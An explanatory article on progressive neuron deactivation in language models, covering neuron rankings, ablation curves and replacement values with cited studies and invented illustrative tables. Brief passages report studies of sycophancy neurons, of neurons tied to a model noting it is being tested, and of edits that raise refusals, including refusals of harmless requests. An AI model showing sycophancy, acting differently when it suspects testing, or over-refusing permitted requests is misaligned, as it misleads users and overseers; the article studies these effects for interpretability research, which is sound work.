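# Progressive neuron deactivation: testing whether a set of neurons causes a behaviour

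## What switching off neurons in growing numbers can show

Progressive neuron deactivation is a method for testing whether a set of neurons in an artificial neural network causes a particular behaviour. The experimenter ranks the neurons by supposed importance, switches them off in growing numbers, and measures after each step how well the network still performs the task in question and other tasks. The method belongs to interpretability, the branch of machine learning concerned with explaining a network's outputs by its internal workings. It derives from lesion studies in neuroscience, in which researchers infer the function of a brain region from what goes wrong when it is damaged.

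An artificial neuron computes a single number, its activation, from its inputs. A language model, a network trained to predict text, can have hundreds of thousands of neurons. Researchers often claim that a small set of them is responsible for some behaviour. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, make this claim about recognising emotions in speech, and *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) makes it about sycophancy, a model's unwarranted deference to the user's preferences. If such a claim is true, it may be possible to correct a fault by changing only a few neurons.

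### Why a correlation is not enough

Researchers usually start by recording neuron activity while the model processes angry speech and calm speech, then find the neurons that are more active for angry speech. Such a neuron may pass information about anger to later parts of the network. But it may instead respond to loudness, since angry speech tends to be loud, or it may respond to anger without any later part of the network using its output. The recordings look alike in all three cases.

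An experiment by Zhao and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. For each neuron, they computed how often it was active while the speaker expressed a given emotion, and they derived several scores from this frequency. One score was the raw frequency, and another was the gap between a neuron's frequency for that emotion and its average over all emotions. They then switched off the top 0.5% of neurons under each score. In Qwen2.5-Omni, switching off the neurons with the highest raw frequency lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on the chosen emotion and 7.3 points on the others. In Audio Flamingo 3, the losses were 34.6 and 35.3 points. These neurons clearly affected accuracy, but their effect wasn't specific to the chosen emotion. When neurons were chosen by the gap score instead, Qwen2.5-Omni lost 13.1 points on the chosen emotion and almost none on the rest. Both scores measure correlations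 between activation and emotion, so the researchers had to switch the neurons off to find out which score had selected emotion-specific ones.

Neuroscientists met the same problem earlier. They long concentrated on cells that clearly preferred one stimulus, and later found that cells without such a preference often carry a good deal of information about the task. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, review evidence that image classifiers behave similarly. How strongly a unit preferred one class of image had little relation to how much accuracy fell without that unit. A finer analysis of the worst-hit class, instead of overall accuracy, found a weak relationship (a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.22). Some highly selective units were critical for their class, but many were unimportant.

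Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ranks claims about a part of a network from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability (one can predict the behaviour from the activations), an effect under intervention, a causal contribution specific to the behaviour, and an account of the mechanism. *A Few Bad Neurons* selects neurons by their importance in predicting sycophancy, which on its own is evidence of decodability. Progressive deactivation is meant to test the next two claims, that intervening on the neurons has an effect and that the effect is specific to the behaviour.

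### What one neuron contributes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Two kinds of layer take turns in updating these vectors: attention layers move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token separately. The neurons in question sit inside the feed-forward layers. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, describe such a layer in a form that makes the role of a single neuron easy to see:

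1. The layer receives the token's current vector, x.
2. Neuron i compares x with its own fixed input weights kᵢ by taking the dot product, and passes the result through a nonlinear function f. This gives the activation, hᵢ = f(x · kᵢ).
3. The neuron also has a fixed output vector vᵢ, which the activation scales to hᵢvᵢ.
4. The layer's output is the sum over all its neurons, h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₘvₘ, and the model adds this sum to x.

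Switching off neuron i means setting hᵢ to zero. This removes the term hᵢvᵢ from the sum and leaves every other term in that layer unchanged. The weights kᵢ and vᵢ stay in the model, so the experimenter can undo the change.

Suppose a layer has three neurons whose activations on some input are 1, 2 and 0, and whose output vectors are (3, 0), (0, 1) and (5, 5). The layer's output is 1·(3, 0) + 2·(0, 1) + 0·(5, 5) = (3, 2). With the second neuron off, the output is (3, 0). Switching off the third neuron changes nothing, even though its output vector is the largest of the three, because its activation on this input is already 0. The effect of switching off a neuron therefore depends on the inputs as well as on the neuron.

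Part of the missing term's effect can be calculated. Geva and colleagues show that if the token's vector were converted straight into word probabilities, the term hᵢvᵢ would multiply the score of each word w by exp(e_w · hᵢvᵢ), where e_w is the vector the model stores for that word. Deactivation removes this factor. It also changes the input to every later layer, and those layers may amplify or cancel the change, so one has to run the whole network to measure the full effect.

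Llama and Qwen models use a design called SwiGLU, in which the activation is the product of a gate and a second value. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes how to switch off neurons in this design by multiplying each gate by a mask that is 0 for the chosen neurons and 1 for all others. Zeroing the gate makes the product zero, so the term hᵢvᵢ disappears as before.

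### The lesion and its formal version

In a lesion study, if damage to a brain region leads to a deficit in some behaviour, the region presumably helped produce that behaviour. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, apply this reasoning to neural networks and state it in the mathematics of causal models. A causal model consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, a mechanism, which is a function that determines the variable's value from the values of the others. A neural network fits this definition exactly. Its variables are the input, all the activations and the output, and its mechanisms are the formulas of its layers.

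An intervention replaces the mechanisms of chosen variables with constants and leaves all other mechanisms unchanged. Deactivating a set S of neurons is an intervention that replaces f(x · kᵢ) with zero for each neuron in S. In the usual notation, M(x) is the model's output on input x, and M(x; do(h = 0 in S)) is its output on the same input after the intervention.

The "do" means that the researcher silences the neuron while keeping the input fixed, angry voice included. Any change in the answer must then come from the loss of that neuron's contribution. A researcher could instead collect inputs on which the neuron happened to be silent and find that the model rarely answered "angry" on them. That correlation would prove little, because most of those inputs would be recordings of people who were not angry.

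Geiger and colleagues also define a successful deactivation. They reduce the network to three variables: the input, the output, and a switch that indicates whether the neurons are off. When the neurons are off, the output must show the expected deficit on inputs that call for the behaviour, and it must match the intact network's output on all other inputs. Even a perfect result can establish only that the network uses the neurons for the behaviour, not how it uses them.

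### Necessary and sufficient

A set of neurons is *necessary* for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when those neurons are off and everything else is in place. It is *sufficient* if setting the neurons to the right values produces the behaviour where it would not otherwise occur. Deactivation tests only for necessity, because it starts from a model that already shows the behaviour. A test of sufficiency needs a model that does not.

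Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. Their example is an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One component copies the word "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and promotes "Prize". Corrupting the copying component makes the completion fail, so the component is necessary. But feeding the model random words and restoring only that component's output does not produce "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing, so the component is not sufficient. Restoring the neuron's output instead does produce "Prize".

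Switching neurons off cannot show that they are sufficient for a behaviour. Testing that requires pushing their activations up or towards a chosen value. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, looked for neurons that respond distinctively to a label such as "happy", both when it is expressed in a voice and when it is described in text. Shifting these neurons made Qwen2.5-Omni answer "happy" to every silent recording. It gave that answer for 20% of the recordings without the shift, and for at most 45% when random sets of neurons were shifted instead. This is good evidence that the neurons are sufficient to produce the answer.

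A weaker kind of sufficiency test keeps the chosen neurons and removes the others. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, pair it with the test of necessity. They measure what fraction of a model's normal performance survives when only the chosen neurons keep their normal activations, and what fraction survives when only those neurons lose them. They replace the removed activations with averages rather than zeros. Ideally, the first fraction is 1 and the second is 0. In Llama 3.1 8B, a set of about 200 neurons came close to both values for subject-verb agreement.

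### One neuron at a time can mislead

Suppose two neurons each contribute 1 to a total, and the behaviour appears when the total reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 1, either neuron is enough and the pair works as a logical OR, but if it is 2, both neurons are necessary and the pair works as an AND.

| Neurons switched off | Total left | OR (threshold 1) | AND (threshold 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
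| None | 2 | Behaviour present | Behaviour present |
| First only | 1 | Present | Absent |
| Second only | 1 | Present | Absent |
| Both | 0 | Absent | Absent |

An experimenter who switches off the neurons one at a time finds both members of the AND pair but neither member of the OR pair, and would naturally but wrongly conclude that the OR neurons have nothing to do with the behaviour. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares this to a standard puzzle from philosophy in which two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so neither seems to be the cause. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) concludes that methods which mainly remove components cannot fully recover OR arrangements. It also describes another arrangement, the ADDER, in which the components' contributions add up, so removing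 each component weakens the behaviour by the amount it contributed.

The remedy is to switch off sets of neurons, but the experimenter cannot know beforehand how large a set has to be. If the example had ten neurons contributing 1 each, and the behaviour needed a total of 4, switching off six would have no visible effect, and switching off a seventh would make the behaviour vanish. A test with five neurons off would therefore make the set seem irrelevant. A test with five hundred off, most of them unrelated to the behaviour, might destroy the behaviour by damaging the model in general. Raising the number in steps is a way to find the point in between.

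Language models contain both arrangements, or something close to them. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". They silenced nearly all the other neurons in the same six layers, then tested every combination of the six. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when the model's next-word probabilities are unchanged and grows as they move further from the original. With all six neurons active, the divergence was 0.06. Removing any single one left it between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing a certain pair raised it to 0.65, removing a third neuron as well raised it to 2.20, and removing all six raised it to 4.56. With only the strongest of the six active, the divergence was 0.68. That neuron can produce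 much of the effect alone, but removing it makes little difference while the other five are active, as one would expect of an OR. In a different group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Mueller cautioned in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous redundant causes in large language models, and suspected that contributions would more often be additive. The six neurons are somewhere between redundant and additive, since they contribute unequally and can partly substitute for one another.

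Six neurons have only 64 subsets, so all of them can be tested, but a hundred neurons have about 10³⁰, which is far too many. Progressive deactivation fixes an order in advance and tests only the first neuron, the first two, the first three and so on, or a selection of these steps. This keeps the number of tests manageable, but the result depends on the order.

### The deactivation curve

Let S(N) be the first N neurons in the chosen order. The deactivation curve A(N) is the model's performance on a task with the neurons in S(N) switched off. For a task with right and wrong answers,

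A(N) = (test questions answered correctly with S(N) off) ÷ (all test questions),

and A(0) is the accuracy of the intact model. Experiments on image classifiers made curves of this kind popular in 2018.

The invented figures below are for a model that answers questions with four options, so guessing would score 25%. The example tests whether the neurons on a ranked list help the model recognise emotion. The control task is identifying the spoken language. The last column gives scores on the emotion task when randomly chosen neurons are switched off instead.

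| N | Emotion, ranked neurons off | Language, ranked neurons off | Emotion, random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| 100 | 78% | 90% | 80% |
| 200 | 61% | 89% | 80% |
| 400 | 34% | 88% | 79% |
| 800 | 26% | 74% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 25% | 41% | 68% |

This is roughly the pattern we should see if the ranked neurons cause emotion recognition. At N = 400, emotion recognition has lost 46 points of its 55-point lead over guessing, while language identification has lost 2 points and switching off random neurons has caused a loss of 1. By N = 1,600 the model is failing at everything, so we could learn little about emotion from a comparison made only there. The small loss over the first hundred neurons is consistent with the claim, since a set with some redundancy should start that way. If language identification had declined along with emotion recognition, the list would have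 contained neurons of general importance. There would be no reason to think the list special if switching off random neurons had done as much harm as switching off the ranked ones.

Lin and colleagues tested three models. In Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, switching off the neurons for a task impaired that task before the unrelated ones, as expected, in all eight combinations tried across the two models. In Qwen2.5-Omni, this took only 0.2% to 0.7% of the feed-forward neurons. In DeSTA2.5-Audio, it happened in two of four combinations. That model also receives a written transcript of any speech, which may partly explain the weaker result, since the model could still use the transcript to reach the answer after the neurons were switched off.

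In *The Emergence of Abstract and Episodic Neurons in Episodic Meta-RL*, an early study of a much smaller network, AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and Spranger (2021) trained an agent to turn towards a cross and then choose the rewarded one of two objects. Some object pairs came back later. They ranked the neurons in the agent's working memory by how fully the agent restored their stored values when a familiar pair returned. As they masked neurons from the top of this ranking, the agent's first choice on familiar pairs deteriorated steeply, by 30% at an early step, while the time it took to find the cross hardly changed until almost every neuron was gone. Masking from the bottom separated the two abilities less cleanly, because it lengthened the search for the cross but also worsened the choice of object, though more gradually.

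## Ranking the neurons before the test

A deactivation curve depends on the order of the neurons as well as on which neurons are in the set. Suppose a behaviour depends on only ten neurons in a list of 100. If those ten are ranked first, the behaviour is gone by N = 10, but if they are ranked last, it persists through N = 90. Both curves end at the same value because the same 100 neurons are then off. A late decline can therefore mean that most of the set is irrelevant or that the order is poor.

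An experimenter who tried several rankings and kept the one with the steepest curve would get a steep curve partly by luck. Fixing the ranking on one set of examples and measuring the curve on another avoids this. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) scored neurons on training questions and switched them off on test questions, using seven models and seven tasks, including law, mathematics and medicine. Accuracy changed little over the first 100 neurons and fell clearly between about 100 and 1,000. Fitting the ranking to the test questions cannot explain this fall, because the ranking was chosen without them.

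### Ways to score a neuron

In the table below, hᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and m is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. A forward pass is one run of the model on one input. A backward pass then computes, for all neurons at once, the gradient ∂m/∂hᵢ, which is the rate at which m changes with hᵢ.

| Ranking | Score of neuron i | Cost |
|---|---|---|
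| Activation difference | Mean hᵢ with the behaviour or stimulus present, minus mean hᵢ without it | One forward pass per example |
| Classifier weight | wᵢ in a classifier that predicts the behaviour from w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b | One forward pass per example, plus fitting |
| Gradient times activation | hᵢ · ∂m/∂hᵢ, averaged over examples | One forward and one backward pass per example |
| Integrated gradients | hᵢ times the average of ∂m/∂hᵢ as activations rise from zero to their actual values | Often 10 to 16 forward and backward passes per example |
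| Single removal | m with the neuron on, minus m with hᵢ = 0, averaged over examples | One forward pass per neuron per example |

Besides the raw frequency and the gap score, Zhao and colleagues tried two other measures of activation differences, entropy and the contrast margin. Entropy is low if most of a neuron's activity falls on one or a few emotions. The contrast margin is the neuron's highest frequency for any emotion minus its second highest. Switching off the top 0.5% of neurons by entropy changed accuracy on the chosen emotion by only about one percentage point in Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio. Switching off the top 0.5% by contrast margin lowered it by 13.5 and 11.7 points, and accuracy on the other emotions rose slightly. One likely reason for entropy's weaker effect is that it depends only on how a neuron's activity is divided among the emotions, so a neuron that is almost never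 active can score as well as one that is often active. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) uses the contrast margin as its default because of its stronger effects under intervention.

A neuron's classifier weight reflects how useful it is for prediction when the other neurons are also available. To get a short list, researchers add a penalty proportional to |w₁| + |w₂| + …, which drives most weights to exactly zero. Claims about "hallucination neurons" are based on this kind of sparse classifier. If two neurons carry the same information, one is enough for prediction, so the classifier may give the other a weight of zero even if the model uses both.

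Gradient times activation estimates the effect of deactivating a neuron. If m were linear in hᵢ, lowering hᵢ to zero would lower m by exactly hᵢ · ∂m/∂hᵢ. The estimate can be badly wrong where the function bends. Suppose m rises with hᵢ until both reach 1 and then stays at 1, and the neuron's activation is 2. The gradient at 2 is zero, so the score is zero, yet switching the neuron off would lower m from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the gradient between 0 and 2. The average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the true effect. In a real model the result is still an estimate, because researchers usually scale many neurons together when computing the average.

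Arora and colleagues compared integrated gradients, run with ten backward passes, with RelP, which needs only one. RelP treats the model's nonlinear parts as linear during the backward pass. RelP gave better sets of neurons in almost every comparison, and they used it to find their set of about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement.

Some experimenters replace an activation with its value on another input instead of setting it to zero. The estimated change in m is then (new value − current value) · ∂m/∂hᵢ. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) uses this form, computes the ranking on one set of examples, and checks the top neurons on another set against two random draws.

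The choice of m matters as much as the formula. On multiple-choice questions, some neurons may make the model more likely to answer with any option letter. If m is the probability of the correct letter, these neurons get high scores even though they don't help the model tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) therefore define m as the probability of the correct letter relative to the four options only. They also ask each question three times with the options shuffled, so that a lucky guess counts for less.

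Single removal directly measures what the gradient methods estimate, but it takes a lot of compute. Qwen3-4B has 350,208 feed-forward neurons, so removing each one once on 100 examples would take 35 million forward passes. Single removal is more practical for a short list of candidates. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) first removed whole attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They then removed single output dimensions, which they call neurons, only within the one to nine heads that passed their tests in each model. Single removal misses redundant neurons, because each neuron in an OR pair scores zero when the other can still produce the behaviour.

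### Neurons that promote and neurons that oppose

Some neurons make a behaviour more likely and others make it less likely. Suppose five neurons contribute +6, −5, +4, −3 and +2 to a total, and the behaviour occurs while the total is above zero. The table shows the total as an experimenter removes the neurons in two orders.

| Neurons off | Largest first, ignoring sign | Most positive first |
|---|---|---|
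| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 3 | −6 |
| 3 | −1 | −8 |
| 4 | 2 | −5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

If the experimenter ignores the sign when ranking the neurons, the behaviour vanishes after one removal and returns after two. If the ranking includes the sign, the behaviour does not return, and the total keeps falling until all the neurons that promote the behaviour have been removed.

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, met this problem in language models. They alter a prompt so that the model's decision changes, and record the change in each neuron's activation, Δaᵢ. When they ranked neurons by the size of Δaᵢ, removing 50 of them had less effect than removing ten. Their explanation is that the larger set included neurons with opposite effects, which partly cancelled. They then scored each neuron by

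Iᵢ = cᵢ · Δaᵢ,

where cᵢ measures how far the neuron's output vector points towards one group of words (such as "No") and away from another (such as "Yes"). This takes two forward passes per prompt and no backward pass. With the new score, the effect grew steadily as they removed more neurons. The comparison doesn't isolate the sign, however. Liu and colleagues rank by the absolute size of Iᵢ, so part of the improvement may come from dropping neurons that react strongly to the altered prompt but have little influence on the answer.

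Cancellation is easier to see in an experiment by Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), from *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, then removed features and counted how many answers flipped. Each feature is a direction in the model's activations, found by a sparse autoencoder (a separately trained network), rather than a single neuron. The number of flips rose until about 96 features were removed, then declined, because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way. The model kept giving confident, well-formed answers throughout, so general damage does not explain the decline.

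Li and colleagues scored neurons using integrated gradients with the sign kept. For each task, they took the 100 neurons with the highest scores ("good") and the 100 with the lowest ("bad"). If a neuron was among the good ones for some questions and the bad ones for others, they set its score to zero. They tested three models on four language tasks. Silencing only the bad neurons raised accuracy by 11% of its original value in Llama 2 7B, 19% in Baichuan 2 7B and 4% in Llama 2 13B. Silencing only the good neurons lowered it by 42%, 46% and 23%. Acting on the 100 neurons with the highest activations had almost no effect.

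Silencing good neurons while doubling the activations of bad ones lowered accuracy further, by 51%, 54% and 33%. The drop was larger partly because Li and colleagues tried every mixture in steps of 10%, from all good to all bad, and reported the one that lowered accuracy most. That drop could not be smaller than the drop from either group alone. The separate results for the two groups are better evidence that both roles exist.

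A deactivation test should have separate curves for neurons with positive scores and neurons with negative scores. Deactivating the negative-scoring neurons should make the behaviour stronger. The sign of a neuron's score also depends on the task. Li and colleagues found neurons that helped on one task and hurt on another.

### Where rankings disagree

Two rankings will share some neurons by chance. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) gives the baseline for unrelated rankings, where the fraction of one top list that also appears in the other is about the length of the list divided by the total number of neurons. For the top 200 of 16,384 features, that is 1.2% of the list, or between two and three features.

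Tiwari and colleagues ranked Gemma's features in two ways. One ranking measured how closely each feature aligned with the weights of a classifier that predicted from Gemma's activations whether a statement was true. The other used the gradient of the model's own answer. The two top-200 lists shared 22 features, well above chance but only 11% of either list. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked high only for the classifier and 1% for random features. On statements not used for the ranking, the difference between the first two groups was smaller, at 12% against 9%. The classifier-only features still carried information about truth, since removing them changed the classifier's output far more than removing the shared ones did, but the model made less use of it.

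Kadir and colleagues made a similar comparison with single removal. Their task was to copy a domain name or an IP address from a record in the prompt. One ranking used the drop in the log-probability of the right answer after removing a neuron. The other used information gain, that is, how much knowing the neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about whether the prompt asks for such a copy:

IG = H(Y) − Σ P(b) · H(Y | b),

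where Y is the label, b is one of eight ranges of activation, and H is entropy. The two rankings put the same neuron first in only one of five models. In three others they chose different neurons in the same attention head, and in the last they chose different heads. Comparing only first places makes rankings look further apart than they are, since a neuron that comes first on one list and second on the other counts as a disagreement. But it is the right comparison for anyone who wants to name a single responsible neuron.

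Both of these rankings score neurons individually. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* that changing two parts of GPT-2 together can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects, so the best set of a given size may not consist of the parts that score highest individually. A greedy search builds a set by repeatedly adding the part that helps most given those already chosen. This accounts for interactions but is slow. Their own method searches over whole sets at once. It gives every part a value between 0 (normal) and 1 (fully replaced), adjusts all the values by gradient descent, and adds penalties that push most of them to 0 and the rest to 1.

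With 10% of the attention heads in GPT-2 medium, the joint search reached 0.203 on a measure of gender bias, against 0.191 for the best individual heads and 0.208 for the greedy search. The joint search took 1.6 minutes, individual ranking 2.8 minutes and the greedy search almost six hours. On feed-forward neurons, the joint search's lead over individual ranking was much wider, since the effect of the joint set kept growing after that of the top individuals had levelled off. The joint search also chose more neurons from the first layer and fewer from later layers than individual ranking did. In Llama 3.2 1B, however, the best 10% of individual heads scored higher than the joint set on the same bias test, at 0.450 against 0.366.

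Interactions between neurons matter more in some models than in others. Liu and colleagues removed pairs of neurons in Qwen3-4B and found that the joint effect differed from the sum of the single effects by about 2% on average. When they removed whole sets in Llama 3.2 3B, the effect was 11% larger than the sum they had predicted for 50 neurons and 37% larger for 1,000. A ranking that scores neurons individually is therefore more trustworthy at the start of a curve than far along it.

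### An audit of seven rankings

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared rankings on a common standard in *Faithfulness to Refusal*. Their unit is a row of a weight matrix in an attention or feed-forward layer. Llama 3.1 8B has about 1.4 million such rows. Setting a row to zero silences one output of that matrix. For two of the three feed-forward matrices, this amounts to deactivating one neuron.

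Eswar and colleagues compared seven rankings in five models. Four did not use gradients or similar signals: random order, the size of a row's weights, weights multiplied by the typical size of their inputs (a method called Wanda), and mean activation. The other three were integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP, which passes credit for the output backwards layer by layer), and a consensus that averages the ranks from these two. They computed the rankings from 128 short passages of Wikipedia text. They then zeroed rows from the bottom of each ranking upwards, and separately from the top downwards, in steps of 5% up to 90%.

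The measure of damage was perplexity, which is roughly the number of words among which the model is undecided at each step. A good ranking should give low perplexity when the rows at the bottom are off and high perplexity when those at the top are off. To measure stability, they recomputed each ranking from only eight passages and correlated it with the full version. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with 30% of the rows off:

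| Ranking | Stability | Perplexity, bottom 30% off | Perplexity, top 30% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66 | 1.5 million |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1.4 million |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8.3 million |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 0.9 million |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 1.0 million |
| Random | – | 762,286 | 0.6 million |
| Weight size | – | 1.05 million | 2.0 million |

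Only the three rankings in the top rows of the table passed, and the pattern was broadly the same in the other four models. In two of those four, removing the rows that Wanda ranked as important did less harm than removing those it ranked as unimportant.

The two most stable rankings in the table were among the worst. Stability means only that more text would not change the ranking much. A neuron's mean activation is easy to estimate from a few passages, but an accurate estimate doesn't help if mean activation is the wrong quantity to rank by. Showing that a ranking hardly changes between samples therefore rules out only noise as a source of error.

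The right-hand column is not very informative, because at 30% even random removal destroys the model. Smaller steps are more useful for a test that starts from the top. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the top 5% of rows by mean activation raised perplexity from 16.5 to 298,000, compared with 260,000 for integrated gradients and 15,100 for random rows. Mean activation therefore did find important rows, but removing its bottom 5% also raised perplexity to 430, compared with 25 for integrated gradients. A ranking can thus produce a steep curve from the top while leaving many important neurons near the bottom.

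Eswar and colleagues also tested a specific behaviour, compliance with harmful requests, rather than general importance. For each request, they measured how strongly the model favoured words that open a refusal over words that open a helpful answer. They looked for rows that pushed the model towards helping, and did so more on harmful requests than on matched harmless ones. They lowered the scores of rows that mattered for ordinary text. In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing 1% to 2% of the rows was typically enough to raise refusal of requests involving hate or crime to between 82% and 95%, with at most 8% of harmless requests refused. The unmodified model refused 49% of the hate requests, and zeroing rows chosen by mean activation instead lowered that figure to 12%.

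These rates are somewhat optimistic, because Eswar and colleagues tried 36 settings for each case and report the best one that kept perplexity and refusals of harmless requests within limits. The edit also lowered accuracy on a mathematics test by 22 to 34 percentage points and raised refusals from 30% to between 57% and 88% on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful.

Integrated gradients and LRP both produced refusal, but with largely different rows. Of all the rows in either top 1%, only 3% to 6% were in both, compared with 0.5% for LRP and a random ranking. Integrated gradients did better than LRP in nine of ten comparisons in the two smallest models, and the methods were about even in the two larger ones.

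Eswar and colleagues call this redundancy, because many different removals lead to the same result. They don't mean that the neurons can substitute for one another. If turning off either of two nearly separate sets makes compliance fail, compliance depended on both. A curve that collapses under one ranking therefore doesn't show that the top-ranked neurons are the only ones the behaviour needs, and another ranking with few of the same neurons at the top may be equally correct.

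### Choosing a ranking

Someone testing a published claim should use the ranking on which the claim is based. If the claim is that the neurons a classifier uses to predict a behaviour also cause it, the neurons should be ranked by classifier weight. Ranking them by gradient would test a different claim.

For someone starting without a list, the best choice is usually a signed gradient score, with an m that contrasts the behaviour with its alternative. It takes little enough compute to run on every neuron, and single removal can then check the top few hundred. No score is best in every model. Liu and colleagues found their own score more effective than gradient methods in Qwen3-4B but less effective in Llama. It is sensible to compare two or three scores on the selection data and choose one before using the test data.

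A joint search suits the different question of how small a set can be and still have a given effect. It returns a set for one chosen size, and the best 100 neurons may not include the best 50, so the results for different sizes may not form a single curve. A greedy search does produce an order, but it is practical only for a few hundred candidates.

Before the test, the experimenter should write down the score, the definition of m, how signs are treated, the examples used, and whether neurons are ranked across the whole model or only within their own layer. Switching off the lowest-ranked neurons on the selection data is also a useful check. If that harms the behaviour, the ranking has put neurons that matter at the bottom.

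## Switching the neurons off: replacement value, position and step size

Once the ranking is fixed, the test is a loop:

```
order = neurons from highest to lowest score   (selection data)
c_i   = replacement value for each neuron i    (selection data)
grid  = 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, ..., number of neurons in order

for each N in grid:
    S = first N neurons in order
    for each task, target and control:
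        for each test example x:
            run the model on x; in each feed-forward layer,
                set h_i = c_i for every neuron i in S
                before the layer adds up its output
            score the model's answer
        A(task, N) = average score
```

The experimenter computes the replacement values once, from the intact model, and does not change the weights. All N neurons are off during the same run. Switching off neurons in an early layer therefore alters the inputs to later layers, but the later neurons in S still take their fixed values.

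The loop doesn't specify which replacement value to use, which tokens to apply it at, or which values of N to try, and each of these choices can change the curve.

### Replacement values

Zero is the usual replacement value, partly because it needs no data. It is neutral only if the neuron's activation is near zero when the neuron is contributing nothing.

| Replacement | Assumption | How it can mislead |
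|---|---|---|
| Zero | The neuron rests at zero | If the neuron is never near zero, the jump itself does damage |
| Mean over reference inputs | The average carries no information about the input | The average may be a value the neuron rarely takes |
| Most common value ("peak") | The neuron rests at its most common value | A neuron may have several peaks |
| Value on a random other input | Any natural value will do | The value carries information about the other input |
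| Value on a contrasting input | The two inputs differ only in what the task tests | The value pushes the model towards a wrong answer |
| Constant fitted to do least harm | The remaining harm comes mostly from lost information | The best constant changes with N |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, compares zero and mean replacement by writing the activation as h = μ + δ, where μ is the average and δ is the part that varies with the input. Zero replacement removes both parts, and mean replacement removes only δ. If a neuron's activation is close to 5 on every input, fixing it at its mean hardly changes anything, because the neuron carries almost no information about the input. Setting it to zero may do serious harm, because training fitted the later layers to a value near 5.

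The effect of fixing a neuron at its mean also depends on the reference inputs used to calculate that mean. Suppose a neuron averages 6 on angry speech and 4 on calm speech. Fixing it at 6, the mean over angry speech, leaves the signal for anger in place. Fixing it at 5, the mean over equal numbers of both kinds, removes the difference between them. Fixing it at 4, the mean over calm speech, removes the signal for anger but may also push the model towards answering "calm".

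That last kind of mean suits tests of whether a behaviour can be suppressed. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) used it on neurons whose activations change when a reasoning model writes that it is probably being tested. They fixed each neuron's activation at its mean over the other sentences in the same chains of thought.

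Taking replacement values from a contrasting input needs more preparation. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe a common example in which a model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". The contrasting prompt changes only the names. The two prompts have to match token by token so that each activation has a counterpart, and many behaviours have no such pairs. Because the replacement depends on the original input, it can also contain information that helps the model answer.

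### Values the network never produces

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement value can do harm. It can delete information the model needed, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure, and it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing.

In one form of spoofing, the model treats the input as if it were a different input. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 for calm voices and 2 for angry ones. Setting it to zero gives later layers the value for a calm voice. The model may still recognise calm voices perfectly and lose accuracy only on angry ones. Overall accuracy would not show this difference, so it helps to measure accuracy for each class separately.

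In the other form, the replacement puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. Suppose a neuron's activation h is 4 for calm voices and 6 for angry ones, and a later neuron computes max(0, 3 − h). On natural inputs, the later neuron's activation is always 0. If the experimenter sets h to 0, that activation rises to 3, and the later neuron's output vector is added to the sum. If that vector disrupts the answer, accuracy drops sharply on every task, including those unrelated to voices. If the experimenter sets h to 5 instead, the later neuron's activation stays at 0, and the model loses only the first neuron's distinction between calm and angry voices.

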